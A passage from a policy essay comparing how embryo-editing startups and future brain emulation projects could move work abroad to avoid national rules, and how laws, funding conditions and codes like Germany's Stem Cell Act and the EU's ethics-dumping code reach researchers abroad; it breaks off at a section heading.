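This arrangement gives American companies a strong reason to start pregnancies abroad but little reason to move their research. They might not be able to edit an embryo in New York and send it abroad, though. The FDA told John Zhang in 2017 that he could not export embryos for mitochondrial replacement, and it would probably treat edited embryos the same way. A cautious company would have to edit abroad as well, or at least repeat there what it had learned at home.

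Congress also has to renew the provision every year. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill, but the full committee restored it within weeks. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the amendment has "held a line" and bought time for public discussion. The companies would like Congress to remove it. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Cathy Tie, the head of Origin Genomics, hopes her company's data will persuade lawmakers.

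Renewed commercial interest has some scientific basis. Ordinary CRISPR can cause large unintended changes in an embryo, including the loss of a whole chromosome. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two new studies that used base editing to change single letters of embryos' DNA with unprecedented precision. One remaining problem is mosaicism, in which the editor changes only some of an embryo's cells. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it cannot tell whether the rest are as intended.

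### Preventive and the United Arab Emirates

Lucas Harrington, a gene-editing scientist, launched Preventive in San Francisco in 2025 with almost $30 million in private money (KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*). Its backers include Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Harrington says the company aims to find out whether editing can safely correct severe inherited conditions. He told NPR (2025) that the field had been "burying our head in the sand" because the subject was controversial.

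In *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025) reported that Preventive had been looking for places where embryo editing is allowed. People familiar with the company also told them that its executives had identified a couple interested in taking part. Harrington called the claim about the couple inaccurate. He has denied trying to evade oversight and says Preventive will not bring a baby to term until research shows the technique is safe.

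In KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, Long said that Preventive was exploring other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates. When the presenter asked whether the company would do the research there and find clients in the United States, Long said her team had not been able to find out.

Embryo editing is probably not legal in the Emirates, at least when the aim is a pregnancy, although several news reports, including The Independent's *Sam Altman and husband reportedly working to genetically engineer babies*, say it is. In a 2020 CRISPR Journal survey of national policies, Françoise Baylis and three colleagues listed the Emirates among five countries that prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo but allow for possible exceptions. They found 70 others that prohibit it without exception and none that expressly permits it.

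The Emirates have since amended their fertility law, and an official could make Preventive's plan lawful by granting an exception. In that case a regulator would have considered the project and allowed it, which is quite different from Preventive finding a country with no rule. None of the news reports cites the provision under which the work would be legal. As of late 2026, there is also no public evidence that Preventive has opened a laboratory or enrolled a couple in the Emirates, so the move is still only one the company reportedly considered.

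### Bootstrap Bio and Honduras

Bootstrap Bio, a California company, was more open about wanting to pursue enhancement as well as prevent disease. On its website, it asked why only the tall should have access to tall genes. According to Alexander and Swetlitz, the company described plans for human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027 to investors and in a public interview with its chief executive, Chase Denecke.

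The planned Honduran trials may not have involved embryos. Bootstrap began with the idea of editing adults' genes to make them more intelligent and later switched to reproductive cells. Alexander and Swetlitz could not tell which of the two the trials were for. Undark, which reviewed a podcast with Denecke, describes the proposal as a trial on adults in Próspera, the privately run zone with flexible medical rules.

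Honduran law would be an uncertain basis for embryo work. The country's criminal law applies inside Próspera, whatever medical rules the zone adopts, and since 2021 the constitution has prohibited any interruption of the life of the unborn. A prosecutor might argue that discarding failed embryos is a crime, although no court appears to have ruled on this. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision against the zones adds to the risk, because a company could lose the permission it went there to get.

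Bootstrap appears to have closed without running a trial in Honduras. It is difficult to raise money for a project that most scientists condemn, and the technical obstacles are large, so the company's failure is weak evidence of whether Honduras would have stopped a trial.

### From Manhattan Genomics to Origin Genomics

Cathy Tie and the biologist Eriona Hysolli launched their company in August 2025 as the Manhattan Project and soon renamed it Manhattan Genomics. It stopped work at the end of that year. Biopolitical Times' *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, published by an organisation that opposes heritable editing, reports that Hysolli said they split over an entity Tie had founded in the Cayman Islands, while Tie called it a matter of corporate governance. Offshore companies can serve many financial purposes, and nobody has reported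 that this one was meant to edit embryos.

Tie launched Origin Genomics in March 2026 and said it would operate exclusively in the United States. That fits poorly with Manhattan's argument that restrictions push research abroad. Origin keeps donated embryos in a New York laboratory, extracts stem cells from them and tests which gene-editing tools can correct the mutations they carry. All of this can be legal if it is privately funded. One couple who spoke to NPR had donated three embryos with a mutation that causes bowel cancer and had also invested in the company.

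Origin wants to offer mitochondrial replacement in the United States if new federal or state legislation allows it. Tie has also named a possible route for editing, state "right to try" laws, which let some patients use treatments the FDA has not approved. This route looks weak because the Ninth Circuit has already rejected a similar argument about stem cell treatments.

Origin may still go abroad if Congress keeps the provision. Tie hopes to persuade foreign regulators as well as American ones, and the company's promise in a press release does not bind it for long. For now, though, Origin has published the clearest commitment about location of any of these companies, and it has chosen to stay in the United States, where the research is legal, and try to change the rule on pregnancies.

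### Considered moves and completed ones

Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, went further in public than any of these companies. At a 2025 conference in Berkeley, California, he raised the possibility of implanting edited embryos in another country and said that a well-funded team could probably do it in 12 to 24 months. The scientific societies' estimate of more than a decade, by contrast, was for the time needed to understand the risks. A company could save most of that time by moving to a country with weak oversight and skipping the safety research, which is what critics fear.

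Since his release from prison, He Jiankui has tried to move in the opposite direction. In June 2025 he announced that he would relocate to Austin, Texas, to continue editing embryos in a new laboratory, and The Niche's *Cathy Tie, He Jiankui’s ex-wife, starts ‘Manhattan Project’ to make CRISPR babies* (2025) reported that someone was funding a laboratory for him there. But Tie, then his partner, had said in May that China would not let him leave. Privately funded laboratory work would probably be legal in Texas, so if Tie's account is right, a travel restriction has done more to keep him in China than any rule about embryos.

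As of the end of 2026, no company is publicly known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo in another country. The rules are only part of the reason, since the technique is not ready and few couples need it for medical reasons. Most people at risk of passing on a disease can use IVF and choose an embryo without the mutation. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 inherited disorders that estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve parents who would pass the disorder to every embryo. Demand for taller or more intelligent children could be much larger, but most such traits depend on many genes, and scientists doubt that editing could change them reliably.

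Mitochondrial replacement, which falls under the same American provision, shows what can happen once a technique works well enough to sell. Emma McDonald Kennedy (2026), summarising a STAT investigation for the Center for Genetics and Society, reports that clinics in countries without regulation routinely offer it to foreign patients, about a decade after Zhang's team used it in Mexico. Many promote it for infertility in general, without evidence that it helps. Alta Charo, a lawyer and bioethicist formerly at the University of Wisconsin, told NPR that she fears similar medical tourism for genome editing.

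The fact that no company has completed a move abroad is therefore weak evidence that the present rules would prevent one. Restrictions on running brain emulations could look equally effective for years only because nobody had an emulation worth running.

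## What a brain emulation project can move, and at what cost

A brain emulation project can move abroad in pieces. Few American stem cell scientists left the country after 2001, but some of their restricted experiments probably moved abroad through foreign partners. A developer might only need to send a file to another country to run an emulation that is restricted at home. Whether that would work depends on how far the project has got, because its parts differ greatly in how fast they can move and how many people would notice.

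Most of the locations and costs in the table come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The last column is inferred from the size and nature of each of the nine parts, because no binding rule yet exists that a project could have moved to avoid.

| Part | Where it is now | How easily it moves | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specimen | Flies and mice in laboratories worldwide; human tissue from surgery and donors | Easily, once chemically fixed | Rarely for animals; human tissue leaves hospital records |
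| Scanning instruments | A handful of sites with several fast electron microscopes | Slowly, at $0.5 million to $10 million each | Yes, through orders and installation |
| Raw images | Near the microscopes or in large data centres | In hours for a fly; in days to years for a mouse | Probably, for a mammal |
| Reconstructed connectome | Public websites, for worms and flies | In seconds for a fly | No |
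| Activity recordings | Laboratories with live animals; more than 50 public repositories | Files in minutes; experiments slowly | Experiments yes, files no |
| Model code | Mostly open-source software | In seconds | No |
| Computing | Almost anywhere for a fly; a few large clusters for a human | By renting machines elsewhere | Only at human scale |
| Specialists | Fewer than 500 people, in several countries | Slowly in person, quickly through partners | Usually, because they know one another and publish |
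| Money | Government grants, foundations and investors | In days | Banks and tax authorities could |

### The size of a fly, a mouse and a human project

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ calculations a second. The range was wide because nobody knew how much biological detail a faithful copy requires. This is still unknown, so Zanichelli and colleagues make estimates for two levels of detail. The simple model treats each neuron as a single point with a firing threshold. The detailed model divides each neuron into five connected compartments with their own ion channels, and its synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Neither model includes long-term learning, so the emulations could not form new memories.

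The next table gives the sizes. A petabyte is a thousand terabytes, an exabyte a thousand petabytes, and a zettabyte a thousand exabytes. A GPU is the type of chip that runs most AI systems.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | Over 50 million | Roughly 200 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion |
| Raw images at 10 nanometres | 80 terabytes | 1 exabyte | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes |
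| Raw images at 25 nanometres | 5 terabytes | 64 petabytes | 128 to 180 exabytes |
| Reconstructed list of connections | 1 gigabyte | 4 terabytes | 2 to 20 petabytes |
| Computing, simple model | One GPU | About 20 GPUs | About 20,000 GPUs |
| Computing, detailed model | One GPU | A small GPU cluster | A cluster close to xAI's 100,000-GPU Colossus |

Some of these figures are rough calculations. The mouse's synapse count assumes that synapses are as dense throughout the brain as in one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, though other regions may be sparser. The size of the connection list assumes 20 bytes per synapse, enough to identify the two neurons it connects and record its strength. The image sizes assume two bytes per voxel (a three-dimensional pixel), and a scan that stores one byte per voxel takes half the space. The GPU counts for the simple model of a mouse and a human come from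 Asimov Press.

Estimates of the number of calculations vary much more. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million calculations a second, which comes to 0.02 to 0.3 petaFLOP/s for the whole brain (one petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion calculations a second). The web edition of their survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s for a mouse and about 10,000 for a human. Much of the gap may come from how programs handle synapses. Many update every synapse about 10,000 times a second, whereas an event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, which can reduce the number of calculations a hundredfold.

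The two editions agree on memory, which matters more in practice. A mouse emulation needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory while it runs, and the web edition gives 1 to 3 petabytes for a human. Over the past two decades, chips' calculation speed has grown much faster than the speed at which they move data, so large simulations spend much of their time waiting for data.

### Sending the images or sending the map

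The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and its images take up 1.4 petabytes. A fast university connection carries 10 gigabits a second. At that speed, sending a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) takes a little over nine days, so sending these images would take 13 days.

Transferring the 80 terabytes of images from a whole fly brain would take about 18 hours. Images of a mouse brain would take about 19 months at the coarser resolution and 25 years at the finer one. Images of a human brain would take more than 3,000 years even at the coarser resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend processing most of the data from a human brain in a data centre beside the microscopes.

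The finished map is far smaller. A list of the fly's 50 million synapses takes up about a gigabyte and can be sent over the same link in under a second. A list of connected neuron pairs, with a synapse count for each, takes up only tens of megabytes, because only about 0.01 per cent of the possible pairs, or roughly two million, are connected. A mouse map would take about an hour to send, and a human one between three weeks and six months.

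Size alone is a weak barrier to moving mouse data. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a compression method that shrinks electron microscope images by up to 128 times without harming the later reconstruction. At that rate, the coarser mouse images would cross the link in under five days. A laboratory could also copy all 64 petabytes, uncompressed, onto about 2,100 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, which would fit in a van. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics*, a plan for mapping a full mouse brain, warns that connectomes become harder to store and share as they grow. That makes sharing them more expensive and less convenient, but a developer determined to leave could probably pay to solve the problem.

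Control over the data is still strongest before reconstruction, for reasons besides size. Few organisations hold the images of a large brain, and a modeller can do little with them until software has traced the neurons and people have corrected the result. An export rule would therefore apply to a few identifiable facilities and to a transfer that a network operator could see. Control is weak after the map is released, because thousands of people may have downloaded it, nobody has a list of the copies, and another transfer looks like that of any other file.

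Holding back the raw images might preserve some control. The published map of connections leaves out the molecules that determine how a synapse behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues expect early whole-brain projects to need images detailed enough to show the inside of cells, because nobody knows yet which details matter. If a faithful emulation needs details that the map leaves out, a team with only the map could build only a crude model. A reviewer could not rely on this, because a later team may learn to infer the missing details from the wiring. Researchers have already shown in mouse cortex that a synapse's size predicts its strength.

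### Recordings need a living brain

Modellers also use recordings of living neurons to set values that the wiring doesn't determine, such as how readily a neuron fires. These files are easy to move, since a two-hour imaging session produces at most about 2 terabytes, which the link can carry in less than half an hour.

The experiments are much harder to move. Most need surgery, and many need animals genetically engineered so that active neurons glow. No team has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once; the closest is the larval zebrafish, at around 80 per cent. In mice the record is about a million neurons, just over 1 per cent of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect full coverage of a mammal's brain to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future.

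The best data come from recording an animal and then mapping the same animal's brain. A collaboration between Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one young zebrafish for two hours before scanning its brain. According to Asimov Press, the project took hundreds of attempts and has cost more than $10 million since 2019. A country would slow a newcomer far more by restricting such experiments than by restricting the resulting files. But modellers elsewhere could still use published recordings, including those from this project.

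### Microscopes that few laboratories have

In a project to emulate a mammal's brain, scanning is the hardest part to relocate. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. Twenty of them, running continuously, would take about four years to image a mouse brain at 10 nanometres. Maintaining each one for three to five years costs about as much as buying it. To scan a human brain within ten years, a project would need roughly 30,000 electron microscopes, in factories the size of a semiconductor plant.

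X-ray methods make a project even harder to move. They depend on synchrotrons, which are particle accelerators the size of a large building, and scientists already compete for time on them. An Asia-Pacific collaboration coordinates about ten synchrotrons to map a human brain, but its target resolution is too coarse to show synapses.

A project can ship the brain to the scanner. A mouse brain has a volume of about half a cubic centimetre, and once technicians have fixed it chemically, it no longer has to be scanned within hours. A developer could therefore kill the animal in one country and have the brain scanned in another. The project would still need approval for the animal experiment in most countries, but it would avoid a review that applied only to scanning.

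Expansion microscopy could make brain mapping less dependent on rare instruments. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses. In 2025, a team led by Tavakoli used the method to trace neurons in mouse cortex with a standard, fairly inexpensive microscope. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years for a whole mouse brain, so a project would require hundreds of them or faster optics. Asimov Press nevertheless counts the method among the advances that could bring the cost of a complete mouse map down to $100 million. A regulator would find hundreds of ordinary microscopes much harder to identify than twenty rare ones, because many biology departments already own ordinary ones.

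### Skilled hands, remote proofreaders and money

A project is also hard to move because it depends on hands-on skill. If a technician loses a few slices of tissue or cuts them badly, the software may be unable to follow a neuron across the gap. Asimov Press argues that people learn this work through years of training, and that chemistry and physics limit its speed, however much computing a team has. A new laboratory in a lenient country could buy the microscopes and still produce poor data for years. Including people in neighbouring fields such as hardware and software raises the number of specialists from 500 to at most about 5,000, but many of the people added have never prepared a brain for scanning.

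A developer would more likely look for a partner than build such a laboratory. Suitable groups already work in several countries. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences is mapping the zebrafish brain, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have run a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, and a Cambridge group helped Janelia map the male fly's nervous system.

Proofreading, the correction of tracing errors, already happens remotely. Proofreading the female fly's brain took 33 person-years. A single mouse neuron with long branches can take 40 hours, and companies pay outsourced workers about $10 an hour. Anyone with a screen and some training can do this, so a project can move the work to another country without moving anything else.

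Software may soon do most of the proofreading. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that proofreading a human brain at 3.5 hours per neuron would take about 300 billion hours. It argues that AI will probably remove this bottleneck and leave physical scanning as the main constraint. Google's PATHFINDER system has reportedly made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images, although other groups have not yet confirmed this on different data. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a total cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, at which price a map of a mouse brain would cost about $70 million. As labour becomes cheaper, the rare skills and machines needed for scanning will make up more of what a project cannot easily replace.

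Money is the easiest part of a project to move across a border, but a project may not need to send it abroad. In 2023 NIH started a $150 million programme to develop methods for mapping whole brains. One of its largest grants, $33 million for a team led by Harvard, seems to have suffered from the agency's change of priorities in early 2025. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the work appears to be continuing without NIH support. Replacing public money will become harder as projects grow, because few private backers could pay for a human emulation on their own. Asimov Press expects the first convincing mouse emulation to cost around $1 billion and the first human one tens of billions, with wide margins of error.

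### How small a running emulation can be

The computing for a mouse emulation would be easy to hide. Twenty GPUs fit in a few servers, and many companies own far more. An emulation can also run below full speed, so memory determines how much hardware it needs at minimum. A recent GPU holds up to 288 gigabytes, so four to seven of them could hold the 1 to 2 terabytes that a mouse emulation needs. If the simpler models are good enough, a developer could run one slowly on a single server.

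Developers have accepted slow runs before. The Fudan team used 14,012 older GPUs to simulate 86 billion neurons, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. According to Asimov Press, the run covered about five minutes of brain activity, which at that speed took at most about ten hours. The team had guessed the wiring from a brain scan a million times too coarse to show single cells, so the run tested computing power and was far from an emulation of a person. But it suggests that a large organisation could already find enough chips but lacks the data.

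Supercomputers are public enough to attract notice. The Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) announced a simulation of the mouse cortex on a machine capable of quadrillions of calculations a second. A human brain emulation on 20,000 GPUs would also be conspicuous because it would draw tens of megawatts, but an outsider could not tell from the electricity use whether the chips were running an emulation or a chatbot. The data centre's owner would know that a large customer had rented the chips but might not know what the customer was running.

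All of this assumes that the simpler models are sufficient. If a faithful emulation needs the molecular detail at the top of the 2008 range, no existing computer could run one, so there would be no emulation to hide. How much detail is needed is still an open scientific question, so a regulator who relied on a shortage of chips could be wrong.

### Embryos and emulations compared

Embryo research uses up scarce donated material. Laboratories can multiply stem cell lines, but living cells need regular care and can change as they grow. A connectome is a file that anyone can copy exactly, and it needs no such care.

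An embryologist also has to be in the same room as the embryo, so an inspector knows which building to visit and which country's law applies there. A programmer in one country could start a brain emulation on servers in a second, for a company registered in a third. Customers could use the emulation from home, whereas foreign patients of a clinic in Panama or Kyiv have to go there in person.

A pregnancy is hard to keep secret because it eventually produces a child. John Zhang and He Jiankui both announced births, and the FDA and the Chinese authorities then acted against them. Patients can also complain, show their injuries to a journalist or sue. An emulation runs on a computer, and whoever operates it controls what it can communicate. Even if it could suffer, people outside the project might never learn that it existed. Exposure would depend on an employee or colleague speaking up, but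 none of the scientists who knew of He Jiankui's experiment warned the public.

Embryos and emulations also differ in how a reviewer could measure time. An embryo develops at one speed, so an inspector can enforce the 14-day rule with a calendar. A developer can pause an emulation, slow it down or restart it from a saved copy, and 80,000 Hours notes that emulations could also run faster than a brain or in many copies. A limit of 14 calendar days could therefore allow anything from a few hours to several years of simulated life in each copy. An inspector would need the software's record of simulated time, which the developer controls.

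A project that still has to scan a brain would be harder to move than the embryo cases suggest. Fertility clinics in most countries already have incubators, microscopes and trained embryologists, so a company that wants to start an edited pregnancy abroad can look for a clinic to work with. A lenient country could host a mouse scan as quickly as Próspera hosted Unlimited Bio's gene therapy only if it already had the necessary machines and people. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the scale of a mouse project to shift the work from scattered university laboratories to a large central facility, which would reduce the number of places able to do it.

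Once someone has published a brain map, moving the work is easier than the same cases suggest. American stem cell scientists needed a second laboratory or a partner to get around the funding limits. A modeller working alone, as Muñoz Arias did, can download a fly's wiring diagram and run it without a microscope. No mouse modeller can do the same until a team has scanned and reconstructed a whole mouse brain.

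## Rules that follow researchers, funders and publications

Once a connectome is public, a restriction that applies only within one country would be easy to avoid. But the connecting factor, the link that brings an activity under a rule, does not have to be where the work happens. Lawmakers can instead use factors such as the researcher's nationality, the source of the money or the journal that publishes the results. Germany has the most experience with a stem cell law that followed researchers abroad, although its parliament seems not to have foreseen how far the law would reach.

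### Germany's cut-off date

The Embryo Protection Act stopped German scientists from deriving stem cell lines but did not mention importing them. In 2000 the researcher Oliver Brüstle asked the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main research funder, to support a project that needed imported lines. *The German Stem Cell Act* (Taupitz 2010) reports that some people took the lack of an import ban as permission and others as an oversight. The DFG put off its decision so that parliament could settle the question.

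The resulting Stem Cell Act, in force since July 2002, bans the import and use of human embryonic stem cells, with exceptions for research. The original terms allowed only lines that laboratories abroad had derived legally before 1 January 2002, from embryos left over from fertility treatment and donated without payment. German applicants also had to show that the research had an important aim and that no other kind of cell would do. The Robert Koch Institute, a federal health agency, decides on each licence after an ethics commission gives its opinion. Anyone who imports or uses the cells without a licence faces up to three years in prison.

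The cut-off date was meant to keep German demand from causing the destruction of embryos abroad. Takala and Häyry (2007) set out the reasoning in *Benefiting from Past Wrongdoing, Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines*. Nobody can encourage an act that is already over, so scientists may use old lines as long as the country firmly refuses newer ones. The American cut-off of August 2001 followed similar reasoning but applied only to federal money, whereas Germany's also bound companies and privately funded laboratories.

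In 2008 the German parliament moved the cutoff date for imported stem cell lines to 1 May 2007, which made its refusal to accept newer lines look less firm. A foreign laboratory could now guess that the date would move again and make new lines for the German market. Taupitz considers this risk unrealistic because that market was small and a single line can supply laboratories for years. He is probably right, but the same facts suggest, as he also concludes, that the original date saved few embryos, if any.

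The drawbacks were easier to see. The older lines had the same contamination problem as those eligible for American grants, and their suppliers often claimed a share in any discovery. Newer lines were available without those conditions, but German scientists could not use them. In 2007 the National Ethics Council proposed replacing the fixed date with a check on whether someone in Germany had prompted each derivation. That would have been fairer to scientists who had played no part in deriving a line, but officials can verify a date much more easily than the reason a line was derived.

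### How advice from Germany could be a crime

Researchers in Germany were liable for work abroad mostly because of the general Criminal Code. Section 9 treats a person who helps with an offence as acting both where the offence happens and where they give the help. German law applies to help given in Germany even if the main act is legal where it takes place. A scientist in Bonn who emailed a colleague in Israel instructions for deriving a stem cell line could therefore commit a crime even though the derivation was legal in Israel.

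It was less clear whether the same applied to research on existing lines. The Stem Cell Act punished unlicensed "use" but did not specify where. Taupitz argues that the Act must have covered only use in Germany, since no German agency could license an experiment elsewhere. On that reading, a colleague's work abroad was not an offence, so a German could not be an accessory to it. But some lawyers disagreed, and no one knew how a court would rule. Even on Taupitz's reading, a German who collaborated closely with a foreign partner might count as a joint offender.

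Professors faced a further risk because the Criminal Code applies to German public officials on official business anywhere in the world, and university staff can count as public officials. A professor visiting a foreign laboratory could be liable for doing the same experiment as everyone else there. The Scientist reported that legal experts commissioned by the DFG advised professors to be careful abroad. Stafford, in *Stem cell collaboration illegal*, reported that officials and lawyers gave a similar warning about advising foreign colleagues on new stem cell lines.

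### What the threat did to collaboration

No one appears to have been prosecuted for such a collaboration. Science|Business' *German researchers call for changes to stem cell law* described the liability as untested. A speaker quoted in Progress Educational Trust's *EU stem cell laws could inhibit research* doubted that Germany would prosecute a scientist who came to work in Britain, but was sure that scientists felt inhibited.

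*Von der EU geförderte Wissenschaftler fordern Novellierung der Stammzellengesetze*, a 2007 report from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, describes two large EU-funded stem cell projects. Partners in one of them regularly visited each other's laboratories to compare cell lines. The German partners stayed away from laboratories that used newer lines because they feared prosecution when they came home. Members of both projects worried that a German who led part of the work would face legal action. German scientists were also unsure whether they could use public money to attend a summer school.

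The German Research Foundation (DFG) warned that scientists might face prosecution for publishing joint papers, according to CORDIS's *German Research Foundation calls for revision of stem cell legislation*. The DFG also knew of researchers who had avoided or left the field. DRZE's *Legal regulation of stem cell research in Germany* adds that German scientists could rarely use the EU money available for this research.

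Most of this evidence comes from organisations that wanted the law changed. The import restrictions and the field's poor reputation in Germany also discouraged scientists, so nobody can say how much of the damage was due to the liability for work abroad. The missed laboratory visits are the clearest effect, because the scientists gave fear of prosecution as their reason.

### What the 2008 reform left in place

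Parliament passed the reform by 346 votes to 228, choosing it over four other bills that ranged from abolishing the cut-off date to banning all imports. The reform moved the date and limited the Stem Cell Act and its penalties to importing cells and using cells located in Germany, so a German scientist could now advise a colleague in Britain on a newly made line.

The Embryo Protection Act did not change, so anyone in Germany who helps derive a stem cell line abroad still risks prosecution. Bundesregierung (2025), the federal government's latest report on the Stem Cell Act, gives the example of a microscopy method that was developed at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg and attracted wide interest abroad. Scientists in Germany may not help foreign colleagues use it on human embryos, even with purely technical matters and even if the colleagues follow their own country's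 rules. The report also mentions foreign scientists who turned down jobs in Germany because of the restrictions, but gives no figure.

Licensed research has become fairly common. By the end of 2023 the authorities had issued 191 licences, and about 100 research groups held at least one. Scientists still object to the cut-off. In July 2026 Germany's main science organisations complained in a lobbying entry that the available lines were often outdated (Allianz der Wissenschaftsorganisationen, *Modernisierung der Regelungen für embryonale Stammzellforschung*, 2026).

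A similar law on brain emulation would need to define "help" before it took effect. Otherwise, neuroscientists might not know whether giving a talk, correcting a colleague's code or sharing a microscopy technique was a crime, and cautious ones would stop doing these things.

### Jurisdiction over people abroad

International law generally allows a country to regulate what its nationals do abroad, and many countries also regulate what their residents do there. Countries commonly limit these extraterritorial rules by requiring double criminality, meaning the act must be a crime both at home and where it happened. Section 7 of the German Criminal Code, for example, covers most offences by Germans abroad only if the other country also punishes them or has no criminal law at all.

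A double criminality requirement would defeat a rule against regulatory arbitrage, because a developer would move to a country where the emulation was legal. A parliament can waive the requirement for particular offences. Germany does so for sexual abuse of children and organ trafficking by its nationals. Britain applies its ban on female genital mutilation to nationals and residents who take part in it abroad. In 2024 Italy extended its ban on surrogacy to citizens who use a surrogate in another country, even if that country allows it. The Italian law is the closest of these to a brain emulation rule, because countries disagree deeply about whether surrogacy is wrong.

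Gathering evidence of a crime committed abroad is harder than establishing jurisdiction over it. The Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016) explains that American investigators need at least the host country's consent, and preferably its help. Constitutional protections still apply if they question an American jointly with foreign police. The defendant's right to confront witnesses also limits the use of testimony recorded abroad. Extradition treaties usually require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, a rule known as double criminality. A country that welcomed an emulation company would have little reason to seize its servers or hand over its staff.

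Some evidence would remain at home, such as bank transfers, employment contracts and messages to colleagues, so it is usually easier to prove that someone helped from home than to prove what happened on a foreign computer. The same approach can produce alarming laws. *Federalism Limits on State Criminal Extraterritoriality* (Cavedon, 2025) describes how Alabama's attorney general threatened to treat arranging travel for an abortion in another state as a criminal conspiracy. A federal judge ruled against him in March 2025, partly because Americans have a constitutional right to travel between states. That right gives less protection to someone who arranges work in another country.

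### When should a country use this power?

In *Circumvention Tourism*, the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen (2012) examines travel abroad for medical services that are crimes at home. His main cases are female genital cutting, abortion, assisted suicide and reproductive technology. He considers separately whether international law lets the home country apply its ban to citizens abroad and whether the country ought to do so. He concludes that a country with good reasons for a ban should usually extend it to citizens who travel, though the case is weaker for reproductive technology.

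Whether a ban should apply to people who travel abroad depends largely on whom it protects. Parents who take a daughter abroad for genital cutting harm a child whom their country has a duty to protect, and the family remains part of that country throughout the trip. Crossing a border is therefore no reason to drop a ban meant to protect her. This reasoning does not extend to bans that protect only public order at home, such as a rule against drinking in the street.

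Cohen also considers whether travel is a useful way to accommodate disagreement. A country might keep a ban that most citizens support while letting the minority act on their own views elsewhere. This argument is most persuasive when travellers bear the consequences themselves, as a terminally ill adult who seeks assisted suicide does. It is weaker for brain emulation, because a researcher who runs an emulation abroad may make it suffer, and the emulation has no say in the decision.

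The duty to protect is less clear for emulations. An emulated mouse made in Singapore is not a citizen of any country, and an emulation of a German citizen would have no settled legal status in Germany. Taupitz argues similarly that a country does not have the same responsibility to protect embryos abroad as it has to protect those at home, especially when countries disagree about what embryos are owed. These points show only that a country need not act. A government that considers emulation without review a serious wrong can still reasonably forbid its own citizens to do it anywhere.

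Prison is a severe penalty for harm that nobody can yet measure. Until there is better evidence that emulations can suffer, a fine or a ban on future research would be easier to justify to a scientist whose host country had approved the work.

### Conditions attached to money

Funders can set conditions on work abroad without a criminal law. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, does not fund reproductive cloning, heritable changes to the human genome or the creation of embryos for research. It can fund research on human embryonic stem cells, but not in a member state that forbids the work. Applicants who plan activities outside the EU must confirm that a member state would have allowed those activities.

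EU funding conditions prevent a European team from using EU money for research that every member state prohibits. But research passes this test if even one of the 27 states allows it. A German participant could not use the money in Germany for research banned there, while a Belgian partner in the same project might do that research legally. The conditions cover only the funded project, not the laboratory's other work.

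Some American grant terms also cover work that the grant does not pay for. An institution that receives any NIH money for recombinant DNA research must follow the NIH guidelines in all such research, including privately funded experiments. Abroad, the guidelines apply mainly to NIH-supported projects, and researchers follow the host country's rules where it has them. Grant holders also need NIH approval before moving a significant part of a project to another country, whether or not grant money pays for that part. An emulation funder would need to combine these two rules in a condition that covered all of a recipient's emulations in every country.

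The law can limit such a broad condition. In 2013 the US Supreme Court held that the government could not require American health charities to adopt a policy against prostitution in return for money to fight HIV, because the requirement affected their speech outside the funded programme. A condition on running experiments is easier to defend than one on opinions. It would still not cover developers who never applied for public money, and a university could try to avoid it by moving the work into a company it did not formally control.

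### Ethics dumping

European officials use the term "ethics dumping" for moving research that would be unacceptable at home to a place with weaker protection, usually a poorer country. It can also be unintentional, when visiting researchers don't know enough about local conditions. To prevent this, the EU-funded TRUST project wrote the *Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings* (2018), which the European Commission adopted as a reference for the research it funds.

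Under the code, researchers should seek local ethics approval even if a committee at home has already approved the project. Research that a rich country severely restricts or prohibits should not go ahead in a poor one unless local conditions justify it, for instance because the disease under study occurs only there. If the two countries protect laboratory animals differently, researchers should follow the stricter standard.

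The clause on animals would suit brain emulation particularly well. Under Sandberg's principle of analogy, a European team that emulated a mouse in a country without animal protection laws would still have to treat it as European law treats a living mouse. The rest of the code fits less well, because it mainly concerns fairness to people and communities in poor countries. An emulation company would more likely choose a rich host with good data centres, such as Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. Outside EU-funded research, teams are free to ignore the code.

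### Employers and investors

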